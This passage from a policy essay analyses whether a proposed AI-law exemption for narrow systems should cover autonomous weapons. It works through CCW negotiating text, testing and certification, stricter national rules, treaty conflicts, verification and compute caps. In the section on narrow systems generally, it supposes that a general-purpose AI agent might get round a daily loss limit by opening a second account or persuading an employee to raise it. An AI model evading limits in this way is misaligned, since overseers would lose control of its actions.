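### Applying the clause to the five example systems

| System | Can people bound its targets, area, time and attacks? | Can they anticipate and limit its effects? | Does it keep the exemption? |
|---|---|---|---|
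| Ship-defence gun | Yes | Yes over open sea, often not in a harbour | Yes, for use at sea |
| Anti-radar loitering munition | Yes | Only where they know what is near the radars | Yes, for areas with few civilians |
| Terminal-guidance drone | The operator picks the target | The operator can look first | Yes, because the clause does not apply |
| Person-seeking drone | Yes | Rarely | Usually not |
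| Weapon run by a general-purpose model | Only with separate software | Hardly, for now | No, because it is not narrow |

The ship-defence gun passes most easily. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes older defensive weapons as responding only to simple shapes, such as projectiles in the sky, with a user on the spot who can notice changes and switch the weapon off. However, if a crew limited the gun to ten attacks and twelve missiles arrived, it would stop with two still coming. Legislators should therefore not write a number into the law, so that crews can set a high limit over empty sea.

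The anti-radar munition meets the mechanical conditions almost by design, because it has a fixed library of signals, limited fuel and one warhead, and it can destroy itself if it finds no target. Whether it meets the condition on effects depends on what surrounds the radars, so its maker could claim the exemption for a munition released for use at sea but not for one released for use over cities.

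The person-seeking drone also meets the mechanical conditions. Its maker can give it a boundary, a ten-minute timer and a single charge, but it could still attack the wrong person within those limits. Only the condition on effects could rule it out. A strict regulator would refuse the exemption for any place where civilians, or soldiers trying to surrender, might appear, while a lenient one might grant it for a mined strip of land between two armies and trust the buyer to use the drone only there.

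The clause does not cover a terminal-guidance drone as long as the operator chooses each target. If the drone also has a search mode, the clause applies, even if the mode is off when the drone leaves the factory and the owner has to turn it on in the settings. Otherwise a company could sell autonomous weapons as guided ones and leave customers to turn on the search mode.

The weapon run by a general-purpose model cannot claim an exemption for narrow systems. But it might escape strict liability through Aguirre's exemptions for small or weak systems, so legislators should attach the clause to every safe harbor. The weapon's maker could then try to comply by adding a simple separate program that blocks any attack outside a marked area, on anything except a recognised tank, or after the third attack. If the model could not alter that program, the weapon's attacks would be about as predictable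 as a narrow weapon's. The weapon would also be much less appealing, since an officer who wants it to stop all supplies crossing a bridge needs it to attack more than tanks.

Overall, the clause ranks the weapons more sensibly than Aguirre's count of strong properties does. The gun that shoots at missiles over the sea ranks high, the drone that hunts people ranks low, and a drone that makes more mistakes is less likely to qualify.

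### What a developer can promise before anyone buys

The CCW text mainly governs how armies use weapons, whereas a developer would claim a safe harbor when building or releasing one. The adopted text no longer refers to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Before the adoption, Turkey put on record that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activities, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A legislator who copied the adopted text would therefore need to work out which of its rules, written for officers, a company can follow.

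Suppose a small company sells software that finds and labels vehicles in video. Its customers include ports, film-makers and a drone manufacturer that supplies an army. The software itself does not use force. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives an example of AI in an assisting role that is similar to this software. It draws an operator's attention to objects but cannot respond to them.

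If the safe harbor borrowed the expert group's definition of an autonomous weapon, which Sari criticises in EJIL: Talk! as too broad, the company could still lose its exemption because of something one customer did. Companies like this are common. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, from the US Air Force's Air University, explains that most of the enabling technology comes from civilian research, although armies need software that is more robust and harder to interfere with.

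It makes more sense to divide the conditions among the companies and people who can meet them.

| Condition | Maker of the recognition software | Drone maker | Army that uses the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of target | Can fix the list of objects the software recognises | Can allow attacks on only some of them | Chooses among those |
| Area, duration and number of attacks | Has no influence | Can build in a boundary, a timer and a counter | Sets the values for each operation |
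| No change of mission | Can sell software that does not learn while in use | Can lock the settings at launch | Authorises any change |
| Deactivation | Has no influence | Can fit an off-switch and a self-destruct device | Decides when to switch the drone off |
| Effects | Can publish error rates | Can test the whole drone and state where it works | Has to judge the place and the moment |

The condition on effects is split among all three because the software company can measure the false-alarm rate, but only the army can count the objects in an area that are not targets. At a rate of 0.1 percent, drones that examined everything in a desert containing 200 such objects would make 0.2 wrong attacks on average, compared with 20 in a town containing 20,000. The software company therefore can't judge whether its product is safe enough without knowing where it will be used.

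Crane makers have a similar problem. They do not know what their customers will lift, so they state a maximum load and fit a device that stops the crane when the load exceeds it. A drone maker could state the conditions in which it has tested the drone, build in limits that match them, and refuse to sell to customers it knows will ignore those conditions. The comparison is imperfect because a crane can weigh its load, but a drone may not be able to detect that it has reached a village. An army at war may also demand a way to override the limits, and a drone with an easy override should not qualify for the safe harbor.

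Under this division, the software company would have to fix the list of objects, sell software that does not learn while in use, and report error rates honestly. That seems fair, and a company that sells only to film-makers should not have to do even this much. But the approach fails if a company publishes its model for anyone to download and modify, because no downstream company then has to accept the other duties. The exemption would depend on what the weapon's builder does, and a drone-maker in a country without such a law could ignore its conditions.

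### Force outside armed conflict

The December draft prohibited weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit "as required by IHL". In war, that phrase supplies a standard, because commanders must weigh expected civilian harm against military gain. Police officers have no military gain to weigh. Legislators also cannot simply extend IHL to them, because it generally allows a soldier to shoot an enemy soldier who poses no threat at that moment, and a police officer may not shoot a suspect who poses no threat.

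The gap matters partly because police forces and border agencies will probably deploy autonomous weapons too, as Reaching Critical Will's *AWS Diplomacy Report* warns. The report also notes that human rights law applies both during and outside armed conflict. Soldiers may also activate the weapons in peacetime. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that the weapons could fail in unanticipated ways in many more situations than those IHL covers. For example, a ship's gun could fire on a fishing boat during a peacetime exercise.

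Human rights law could supply the missing standard. The ICRC summarises it as allowing people to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and requiring proportionality, precaution and accountability. The safe harbor could require that a person decide at the time that force is necessary and nothing gentler would work, that the force be proportionate to the threat, that the system warn people first where possible, and that it keep a record for later review.

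No system that selects people by itself could meet this condition. A target profile can describe the knife in a man's hand, but it can't capture whether he is cutting rope or would drop the knife if an officer shouted. The condition would still allow software that steadies an officer's aim after the officer has decided to fire.

Systems that target objects are easier to accept. An airport might want a device that catches stray drones in a net before they reach the runway. It would use force only against a machine, over ground that the airport keeps clear, and the worst likely result of a mistake is that a hobbyist loses a camera drone. Staff could reasonably authorise it in advance instead of approving each catch. An automatic gun that disables cars at a border crossing is different, because each car has people in it.

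Legislators should write the standard out in full, not just require compliance with human rights law, which mainly binds governments. Otherwise, a company that guards a warehouse could say that the condition does not apply to it. Legislators would also need a rule for makers who sell the same drone to armies and police. The simplest rule would apply the stricter standard unless the maker sells the drone only for armed conflict.

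### Who would certify the conditions

Aguirre would have developers submit a safety case to an agency or an accredited auditor. For weapons, either would quickly run into secrecy. To check the anti-radar munition's library, an auditor would need to know which enemy radars it recognises, and that information would also be useful to the enemy. Turkey stated that the expert group's report should not be read as requiring anyone to share source code or training data. Other governments probably feel the same about their own weapons.

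An auditor paid by the manufacturer has a reason to approve the weapon, and so does a defence ministry that wants it. A civilian agency would be more independent but might not get to see enough to judge the weapon.

The agency could do part of the work without source code or other secrets. It could fly the drone over a marked field to check whether it turns back at its boundary, shuts down after ten minutes and blocks a fourth attack. A military test unit with the classified data could check how well the drone recognises its targets and give the agency the error rates. This would be only a partial solution, because the agency would have to trust those figures.

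Testing can also show less than one might expect. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, it has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through n trials without a failure. To be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 trials, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. A hundred flights without a failure show, with the same confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3 percent. That might be good enough for a boundary that the drone rarely reaches, but it is a weak guarantee for a self-destruct device on a weapon that an army will launch by the thousand.

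A computer can run a recognition program on 3,000 pictures quickly, so the choice of pictures matters more than the number of trials. Colijn and Podar (2025), of the advocacy group Encode Justice, explain that data scientists commonly divide one dataset at random, train a model on one part and test it on the other. Suppose an army takes 10,000 pictures on one training ground during one summer and keeps 2,000 for the test. The test pictures show the same fields and the same tanks in the same light, so a high score is little evidence that the program will work in a town in winter. No dataset can include the tricks that an enemy will invent after seeing the weapon.

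The December draft called for realistic simulations in testing. During the negotiations someone removed the word "realistic", and one delegate asked to restore it, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The delegate also said that "predictable" and "explainable" have separate technical meanings, and suggested that a weapon should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement.

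Testers could measure fairly directly whether officers can anticipate a weapon's effects. Before each trial mission, trained officers would read the test results, look at the area and write down how many objects they expect the weapon to attack and which kinds. If they give ranges they are 90 percent sure of, the outcome should fall within those ranges in about nine of ten missions. If it does so in only half, the officers cannot anticipate the weapon's effects, however accurate the weapon is. This would test the officers and the weapon together, as the condition on effects intends. It would not show whether tired officers under fire would predict as well.

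Davidovic and Regan (2023), in *AI Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, argue that testing should be "cradle to grave" and modular. Testing throughout a weapon's life matters because the weapon changes. IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* observes that older, badly maintained systems become less reliable and that predictability is a matter of degree, so a certificate should expire. Testing each part separately would make updates easier, because a new recognition model would not require repeating the boundary tests. But the drone would still need some trials as a whole, since a model that recognizes targets from further away might make it attack earlier and from a different angle.

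Frequent retraining, as in Ukraine, would strain even this arrangement. An army that wanted 3,000 new flights for an update every two weeks would have to fly more than 200 a day. Testers would have to rely mostly on recorded video for the updates. When an update adds a new type of target, legislators could suspend the exemption until someone has tested the update in flight.

### Copying the text or following its changes

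Legislators could copy the conditions into their own law, or refer to the CCW text "as amended" so that the law changes with it. The text is likely to change. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, In den Bosch told delegates after the adoption that the work was not complete, and the expert group had recommended that states endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". The group now has until 2028 to develop an instrument.

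Following the changes would spare legislators from repeating the work and keep national laws similar, which helps companies that sell in several countries. But it would also carry any weakening of the text into national law, and the text became weaker between July and September 2026. If states write a new protocol, it may not count as an amendment of the expert group's report, in which case national law would still refer to a document that everyone else had abandoned.

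Copying is safer because the limits the clause needs have been fairly stable. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), the expert group's 2023 report called on states to limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations. The December 2025 draft set out similar limits in more detail. Delegates changed the definition of an autonomous weapon and the requirements of predictability and reliability much more, so legislators would do better to write those parts themselves. Reuters reports that the United States also sought flexibility on human judgement, which suggests that the wording on that point may change again.

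A copied law can become outdated, but legislators can schedule a review for 2029, after the expert group reports. They could let the regulator tighten the conditions before then but require a vote to loosen them. They should also define the terms they borrow. Otherwise a manufacturer could cite Turkey's broad reading of mission parameters and argue that "anything that moves in this valley" is a limit on targets.

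### Would this be a better condition for all narrow systems?

The clause concerns weapons, but similar limits could apply to any narrow system that acts by itself and can do serious harm. An insulin pump could have a maximum dose per hour. A trading program could have a maximum loss per day, after which it stops until a person restarts it. A driverless taxi could stay within streets where its maker has tested it and pull over when something goes wrong. Each limit addresses the harm people fear, whereas a system's inability to do unrelated tasks does not make it safer.

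Such limits can help even when nobody can predict what will happen. In the earlier example, an exchange between two automatic systems grew to about 58 shots by the tenth reply. If each system could fire only ten shots before a person had to authorise more, the exchange would end after at most 20 shots, and neither side would need to know the other's secret rules. As with the ship-defence gun, the drawback is that a side that really is under attack might run out of permitted shots at the worst moment.

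Aguirre's proposal already leans this way, since one of his safe harbors is for systems whose makers can guarantee they are safe and controllable. But a developer whose system qualifies as narrow never has to give that guarantee.

Dropping lack of generality altogether would be a mistake, though, because a system's narrowness gives people a reason to believe that its other limits will hold. A trading program that can only buy and sell shares will stop at its daily loss limit if the limit works as designed. A general-purpose agent might get around the same limit by opening a second account or persuading an employee to raise it. Its developer can block the workarounds that testers think of, but the more a system can do, the more workarounds there are. Tests of a narrow system cover a larger share of what it could do, so their results deserve more confidence.

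Lack of generality is also easier to check than limited effects. A chess program doesn't need its effects certified, and neither does a program that predicts protein shapes and leaves people to decide what to do with the results. Requiring developers to prove that every narrow system has limited effects would burden the makers of thousands of harmless products and leave the regulator less time for drones.

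It would be better to combine the two. A narrow system that does not act by itself, or that could not do serious harm if it did, would keep the exemption as Aguirre proposes. One that acts by itself and could injure people or cause large losses would also have to meet limits on its scope and effects. These limits would not cover the virology system that Aguirre wants to put in a higher tier, because it only gives advice. Legislators would still need a separate rule for advice that could help someone start a pandemic.

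## Should a safe harbor override weapons law with a stricter rule?

A national safe harbor could reasonably be stricter than weapons law in one respect, by refusing its exemption to any weapon that selects people as targets. Broader rules would also exclude defences that save lives, and a worldwide ban would need the support of governments that have so far refused one.

Refusing an exemption is a mild override of weapons law. An army could still buy the person-seeking drone, but its maker would face strict liability. An AI law that prohibited the drone would go much further. Most people who want stricter rules want prohibitions in weapons law, so legislators would be using the lines these people draw for the smaller purpose of deciding which weapons get an exemption.

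### Three stricter rules

The narrowest rule would not exempt weapons that select human targets. The ICRC would ban such weapons, and Stop Killer Robots wants any treaty to ban them. *Areas of Alignment* (2021), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, proposed prohibiting them and every weapon that lacks meaningful human control. Project Ploughshares' *Submission on autonomous weapons systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* would also prohibit autonomy in weapons of mass destruction.

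A broader rule would exclude all lethal autonomy, whether the weapon targets people or occupied vehicles. Its plainest statement is a 2018 pledge that "the decision to take a human life should never be delegated to a machine". The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* page lists 5,218 signatories.

The strictest rule would require a person to approve every attack, and several members of the US Congress have proposed something close to it. The Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026) describes a bill that would require human authorisation before the Pentagon fires autonomous weapons to kill. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports a House bill that would have humans make the final decision whenever the US military uses lethal force. Both bills concern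 killing, so a rule that also covered attacks on uncrewed missiles would be stricter.

In the table, "keeps" means only that the rule doesn't remove an exemption the weapon could otherwise claim.

| System | No human targets | No lethal autonomy | Human approval of every attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship-defence gun | Keeps | Loses, if it could kill someone | Loses, in automatic mode |
| Anti-radar loitering munition | Keeps | Loses, because radars often have crews | Loses, unless a person confirms each radar |
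| Terminal-guidance drone | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Person-seeking drone | Loses | Loses | Loses, unless a person approves each strike |
| Weapon run by a general-purpose model | Loses, if it can select people | Loses | Keeps, if a person approves each attack |

The rule against human targets is the approval rule applied only to people. If a machine may not select a person as a target, a human has to. The two rules differ over objects, and there the rule against human targets can look arbitrary, since a drone could select a tank and kill its crew of four but could not select a single rifleman. The best defence is practical, because hardly any civilians drive tanks, whereas a rifleman may be a farmer with a gun, or may be wounded or trying to surrender. That defence will not satisfy someone who thinks it wrong for a machine to choose whom to kill, because a machine that selects the tank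 still kills its crew.

The rule against lethal autonomy is hard to apply because whether a weapon kills anyone depends on what it hits. A ship's gun kills nobody when it fires at an uncrewed missile, but the same gun could shoot down an airliner. An exemption for weapons built to stop missiles would have covered the Patriot battery that destroyed the Tornado in 2003 after misidentifying it as a missile.

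### Defences that are too fast for approval

Under the approval rule, an officer who needs ten seconds per decision could approve at most two shots in the 28 seconds a fast missile takes to arrive from the horizon. If six missiles arrived at once, the crew would have to hold fire on four of them or break the rule.

Human approval is impossible for fast missiles, but for slow drones it depends on having enough officers. Suppose 20 drones approach a city at 50 metres per second and radar detects them 10 kilometres out. The defenders have 200 seconds, so one officer can consider each drone for ten seconds, and a second officer would double the number they could handle. A law that treated all air defence alike would therefore be either too strict or too loose.

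The rule would be clearer with an exception for defence against uncrewed objects that leave no time for a decision, limited to places where the crew can keep aircraft and boats away. If switching on the automatic mode counted instead as approving every shot that follows, the rule would no longer exclude anything, because an officer who launches a person-seeking drone could claim the same approval.

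Jamming only partly justifies making attack drones autonomous. Both sides in Ukraine fly some drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands that radio jammers cannot block. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag on trees, and a munition that circles for hours could hardly use one. But for many short attacks, an army could keep a person in control if it had a legal reason to.

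Approval also guarantees less than its supporters hope, since people approved the shot at the Tornado. *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a bill with a different emphasis, which would require designated decision-makers who can in practice override or terminate a system. The ship-defence gun could pass that test because its crew can switch it off, but a munition without a data link could not, however carefully an officer had planned its launch.

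The American proposals are also weaker than they first appear. Responsible Statecraft quotes Slotkin's bill as forbidding autonomous killing "without appropriate levels of human judgment", which is much looser than the authorisation her press release describes. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee put the same phrase into its draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027, and Directive 3000.09 already contains it. Under that standard, setting a munition's area and targets before launch might count as enough judgement. Writing the phrase into a statute would still prevent the Pentagon from dropping it by rewriting its own policy.

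The Debrief's *We Must Act Now* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Adam Schiff that would require meaningful human control of semi-autonomous weapons as well, so it could cover the terminal-guidance drone, which none of the three rules covers.

### Does the Future of Life Institute contradict itself?

The Future of Life Institute campaigned against autonomous weapons long before it published Aguirre's essay. In *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, Jones (2020) says the ideal outcome is a binding treaty banning them. His definition excludes missile defence, because its target is not human, and weapons that keep a person in control.

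The Future of Life Institute has since adopted the two-tier structure in *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024), which would prohibit systems that target people or operate without meaningful human control and would limit the others in time and space. In *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026), the institute's chair says the United States and the world should prohibit "fully autonomous weapons systems". These positions are consistent if "fully autonomous" means without meaningful human control.

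They are also formally consistent with Aguirre's proposal, since a narrow weapon could be exempt from his strict liability and still be illegal under the treaty the institute wants.

The reasoning is harder to reconcile. Aguirre wants strict liability for AI that the law should treat as abnormally dangerous. Jones argues that small, cheap autonomous drones would be a new class of weapon of mass destruction, and Tegmark makes a similar claim about such weapons in the hands of terrorists. If they are right, it is odd for the maker of those drones to face the milder liability meant for less dangerous products merely because the drones can't do anything else. This matters more while no treaty exists, because the exemption would apply without the ban that is supposed to deal with the drones.

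Tegmark's statement adds that "all AI systems should be under meaningful human control". Aguirre's ideal of Tool AI also favors human control, but his safe harbor for narrow systems doesn't require it. He and the institute could remove this inconsistency by adding one sentence that denies the exemption to weapons that select people as targets. His essay gives no reason to object, and he already accepts that some narrow uses belong in a higher tier.

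### Could a permission for narrow AI displace weapons limits?

A law that permits narrow AI could also override weapons law in the other direction, by cancelling the limits on narrow weapons. Nobody prominent seems to propose this, and Aguirre doesn't. No national AI law could exempt an army from the law of armed conflict.

The closest practical case is the Pentagon's demand that AI companies accept unrestricted military use. Ford's *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use* (2026) reports that officials threatened to use Cold War-era legislation to make Anthropic comply. Amodei's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) says the Department of War already used Claude extensively for tasks such as intelligence analysis. But Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon rejected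 those limits on 27 February 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took this as a sign that the department is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

OpenAI then agreed to terms that allow "all lawful purposes", according to City News Service. The contract also bars its system from independently directing autonomous weapons in certain cases, but law, regulation and department policy define those cases. The contract therefore leaves weapons law in place but removes the company's own limits. The remaining restrictions come from law, which currently has few provisions specific to autonomous weapons, and from policy that the department writes.

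American courts already give arms makers a safe harbor. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a defective design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A company that built a person-seeking drone to the Pentagon's specifications could rely on this defense whether or not an AI law exempted it. To change that, Congress would have to say explicitly that the new liability applies despite the defense. Otherwise the stricter safe harbor would mainly affect sales to police forces, private guards and foreign buyers.

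A badly drafted statute could also override stricter weapons laws by accident, though nobody proposes doing so. For example, if a federal law said that narrow AI "shall be permitted" and overrode all state rules on AI, it might void a state's ban on police use of drones that select people as targets.

### When a stricter treaty meets a looser one

Suppose the CCW's parties adopt a protocol in 2028 that limits autonomous weapons, and some of them later sign an AI agreement that bans the person-seeking drone. Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 treaty on how treaties work, covers successive treaties on the same subject:

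- Between two states that have joined both, the earlier treaty applies only as far as it is compatible with the later one, so the ban would prevail.
- Between a state that has joined both and a state that has joined only one, the treaty they share governs, so they would owe each other only the protocol's limits.
- If a treaty specifies that it is subject to another, the other prevails.

A state that joined both the protocol and the ban would still be bound by the ban toward the other states that had accepted it. If Austria had joined both, Ireland had accepted the ban, and Turkey had joined only the protocol, Austria could not use the drone against Turkey without breaking its promise to Ireland.

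A stricter treaty seldom conflicts with a looser one, because a state can obey both by not having the weapon. For example, a 1996 CCW protocol restricts anti-personnel mines, and a 1997 treaty bans them. France belongs to both and has no difficulty complying, while the United States has joined only the protocol.

Weaker rules that come later are more troublesome. In 2011 the United States and others sought a CCW protocol banning only older cluster munitions, after more than a hundred states had signed a treaty banning nearly all cluster munitions. About fifty governments objected, and the proposal failed. The stronger treaty would have continued to bind its members, but the objectors feared that a weaker text would legitimize the weapons it still allowed.

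An international AI agreement that expressly permitted narrow systems could have the same effect on autonomous weapons. Its drafters could guard against this with a clause stating that the agreement does not make any weapon lawful and that members may adopt stricter rules. The clause would lose them very little support, even among governments that reject any ban.

### What a national law can do to foreign armies

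A treaty binds only the states that accept it, and a national law has even less power over foreign armies. Courts in one country generally cannot hear claims against another country over what its soldiers did in war, so an Irish law could not make Russia pay for a drone strike. The International Court of Justice confirmed the rule in 2012, when it found that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing claims over Nazi crimes.

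A stricter Irish law could apply to Irish companies, their exports, products sold in Ireland, the Irish police and army, and perhaps Irish investors in foreign arms makers. Belgium, for example, banned anti-personnel mines in 1995 and cluster munitions in 2006, both before an international treaty existed, and in 2007 it forbade investment in companies that make cluster munitions. These laws did not stop foreign armies from using the weapons, but they gave other governments working statutes to copy.

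Aguirre warns that a developer can usually get around a local prohibition by moving elsewhere. That is a serious problem for a rule meant to prevent superintelligence, because one laboratory anywhere could defeat it, but it matters less for a safe harbor. If an Irish drone company moved abroad to avoid strict liability, Ireland would lose the company but would not have certified the drone.

### Lessons from landmines and cluster munitions

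In May 1996, states in the CCW agreed only to restrict anti-personnel mines, which disappointed governments that wanted a ban. That October, Canada invited any willing government to negotiate one, and governments signed the landmine treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. Norway led a similar process on cluster munitions, which produced a treaty in 2008. Neither treaty needed the consent of the largest military powers, and the United States, Russia and China have joined neither.

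After recent departures, the landmine treaty has about 160 members and the cluster munition treaty a little over 110. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries that supported a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Some of those countries might still refuse to sign a treaty that their allies reject. To address this worry, the cluster munition treaty allows members to take part in joint operations with non-members, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably need a similar provision for NATO members.

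The bans had real effects. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and explosive remnants fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, though clearance work was also part of the reason, and casualties later rose again as wars spread. The stigma also affected companies in countries outside the treaties. In 2016 Textron, then described as the last American maker of cluster munitions, said it would stop making them, citing falling orders and the political climate.

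The bans also have clear limits. Russia has used both anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions extensively in Ukraine. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions from 2023 and later approved anti-personnel mines, although Ukraine belongs to the landmine treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving that treaty. Lithuania also left the cluster munition treaty that year, the first country to do so. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the landmine treaty, which has no provision for suspension. Under the treaty, a withdrawal by a country at war takes effect only after the war ends.

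Countries that feel safe can accept a ban more easily than countries that expect a neighbour outside the ban to invade. Autonomous drones would make this problem worse. In 1997, campaigners could argue that mines had limited military value and that armies could do without them. That argument is much harder to make about drones that keep working under jamming, and governments near Russia would be among the last to accept it.

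The cluster munition talks also count against the claim that states must agree on a definition of autonomous weapons before they can negotiate. As the Future of Life Institute points out, those talks opened without a definition and settled it at the end. The definition they reached is awkward for anyone who wants to ban all lethal autonomy, because it spares certain munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition can detect and engage a single target object. Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell, for example, releases two submunitions that search the ground below for armoured vehicles and fire at what they find. In 2008 negotiators treated that ability as a reason for leniency, because a submunition that looks for a tank is less likely to kill a child who picks it up years later. A rule against lethal autonomy would prohibit a weapon that the earlier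 treaty deliberately exempted.

### Verifying that a person decides

An inspector can count mines in a warehouse but may not be able to tell a remotely piloted drone from an autonomous one, because they may be the same machine. Both have a camera, a small computer and usually a radio. A remotely piloted drone becomes autonomous if a software update makes it attack the first object that matches its target description, and an army could install that update on thousands of drones in an afternoon.

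If 1 percent of the drones in a fleet of 10,000 carry forbidden software, inspectors who examine 100 chosen at random have about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The result would apply only to the day of the inspection.

The landmine treaty raises a smaller version of this problem, because it allows a Claymore mine set off by a soldier but bans one set off by a tripwire. Some governments altered their Claymores so that they could no longer take a tripwire. The equivalent for a drone would be a computer that cannot release the warhead without a fresh signed command from an operator. A regulator could test this in drones sold domestically, but an enemy would have no reason to let anyone test its drones, and an owner could replace the computer.

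Signed records of each approval would help investigators establish after an attack that somebody pressed a button, but not how long that person looked at the picture. Wreckage can also provide evidence, but in Zaporizhzhia it did so only because the makers had not encrypted the software. They will probably encrypt it in future if evidence of autonomy can get them into trouble.

A treaty can do some good without inspections. Jones cites the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no enforcement mechanism, as a net benefit. But the Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme for years. Verification is less of an obstacle for a safe harbor, because a developer has to supply evidence to get the exemption, such as how its drone chooses targets.

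### Why caps on computing power would miss these weapons

Aguirre's limit on superintelligence is easier to check because it depends on hardware. He would cap the training of any AI system at 10²⁷ operations. Training the AI for a small weapon takes far fewer operations, as the example of a racing drone shows.

Swift, an autonomous drone that beat human champions in 2022, learned to fly in simulation. Its training took 50 minutes on one workstation with an Nvidia RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 30-Series Ampere Architecture Deep Dive* gives the card's peak speed as 35,686 billion operations per second, so the training used at most 1.1 × 10¹⁷ operations. Aguirre's cap is about nine billion times higher. The network that flies the drone has about 21,000 adjustable numbers, whereas large general models have billions or trillions.

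This leaves out some of the work. Swift needed further training on real flight data, which added about a fifth more simulated practice, and it used a separate network to recognise the gates on the course. It also knew the course in advance and chose no targets. A weapon would need a recognition model trained on many pictures of vehicles or people. But even if training that model took a million times as much computing as Swift's flight training, the total would be about 10²³ operations, one ten-thousandth of the cap.

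Newer racing systems also fall far below the cap. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes drones that learned to race against one another in about 27 hours on a single, faster graphics card, not counting the earlier training of some of their opponents. At that card's peak speed of roughly 8 × 10¹³ operations per second, this is about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a hundred-millionth of the cap.

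Aguirre would also limit a system's speed to 10²⁰ operations per second. A fleet of a million drones, each carrying a computer capable of 10¹² operations per second, would reach 10¹⁸, or 1 percent of the limit. He would start monitoring chips more closely at clusters capable of 10¹⁸ operations per second, equal to about 28,000 of the cards that trained Swift.

Lowering the cap would not help. By Aguirre's figures, AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4, or around 2 × 10²⁰ operations. A cap low enough to cover the racing drone would also ban AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and would exceed that cap by a factor of about two thousand. A rule about autonomous weapons has to depend on what the software does when someone connects it to a warhead.

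### Would a weapons ban wreck an agreement on general AI?

The United States might refuse a cap on general AI if the same agreement also banned its drones. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute listed South Korea and Japan among ten states opposed to new law on these weapons, and both countries are important to the supply of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. China, which was not on the list, has committed to very little, saying it would support a ban on fully autonomous weapons "if and when conditions are ripe".

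The strongest reply comes from Jones, who thinks that if states cannot prevent an arms race in autonomous weapons, it is "nearly impossible" to see how they would avoid a reckless race towards artificial general intelligence. On this view, governments should practise on weapons first, and leaving weapons out wastes the chance to build habits of cooperation.

Two differences between autonomous weapons and general AI weaken this argument. A drone that selects its own targets gives its owner an advantage over the enemy, whereas Aguirre argues that superintelligence would escape its owner's control. A government that believed him would have a selfish reason to stop developing it, even if it planned to keep its drones. The cap is also much easier to verify than a limit on autonomous weapons. Failure to agree on weapons would therefore be discouraging, but it wouldn't show that an agreement on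 general AI was impossible.

The 1963 nuclear test ban gives some support to taking the easier agreement first. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree on inspections. The arms race went on, and underground testing continued for decades. But the treaty ended most of the fallout, and the same three governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty five years later.

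So the objection is a good reason to keep a weapons ban out of an international agreement on general AI, but a poor reason for a national legislature to exempt person-seeking drones. Washington would not abandon a cap on superintelligence because Irish drone makers faced strict liability. The difficulty would be greatest in the United States, where the Pentagon and its suppliers might oppose an AI bill that covered their weapons. American legislators who expected that opposition could start with drones sold to police and private buyers, where the military has less at stake and IHL offers no protection.
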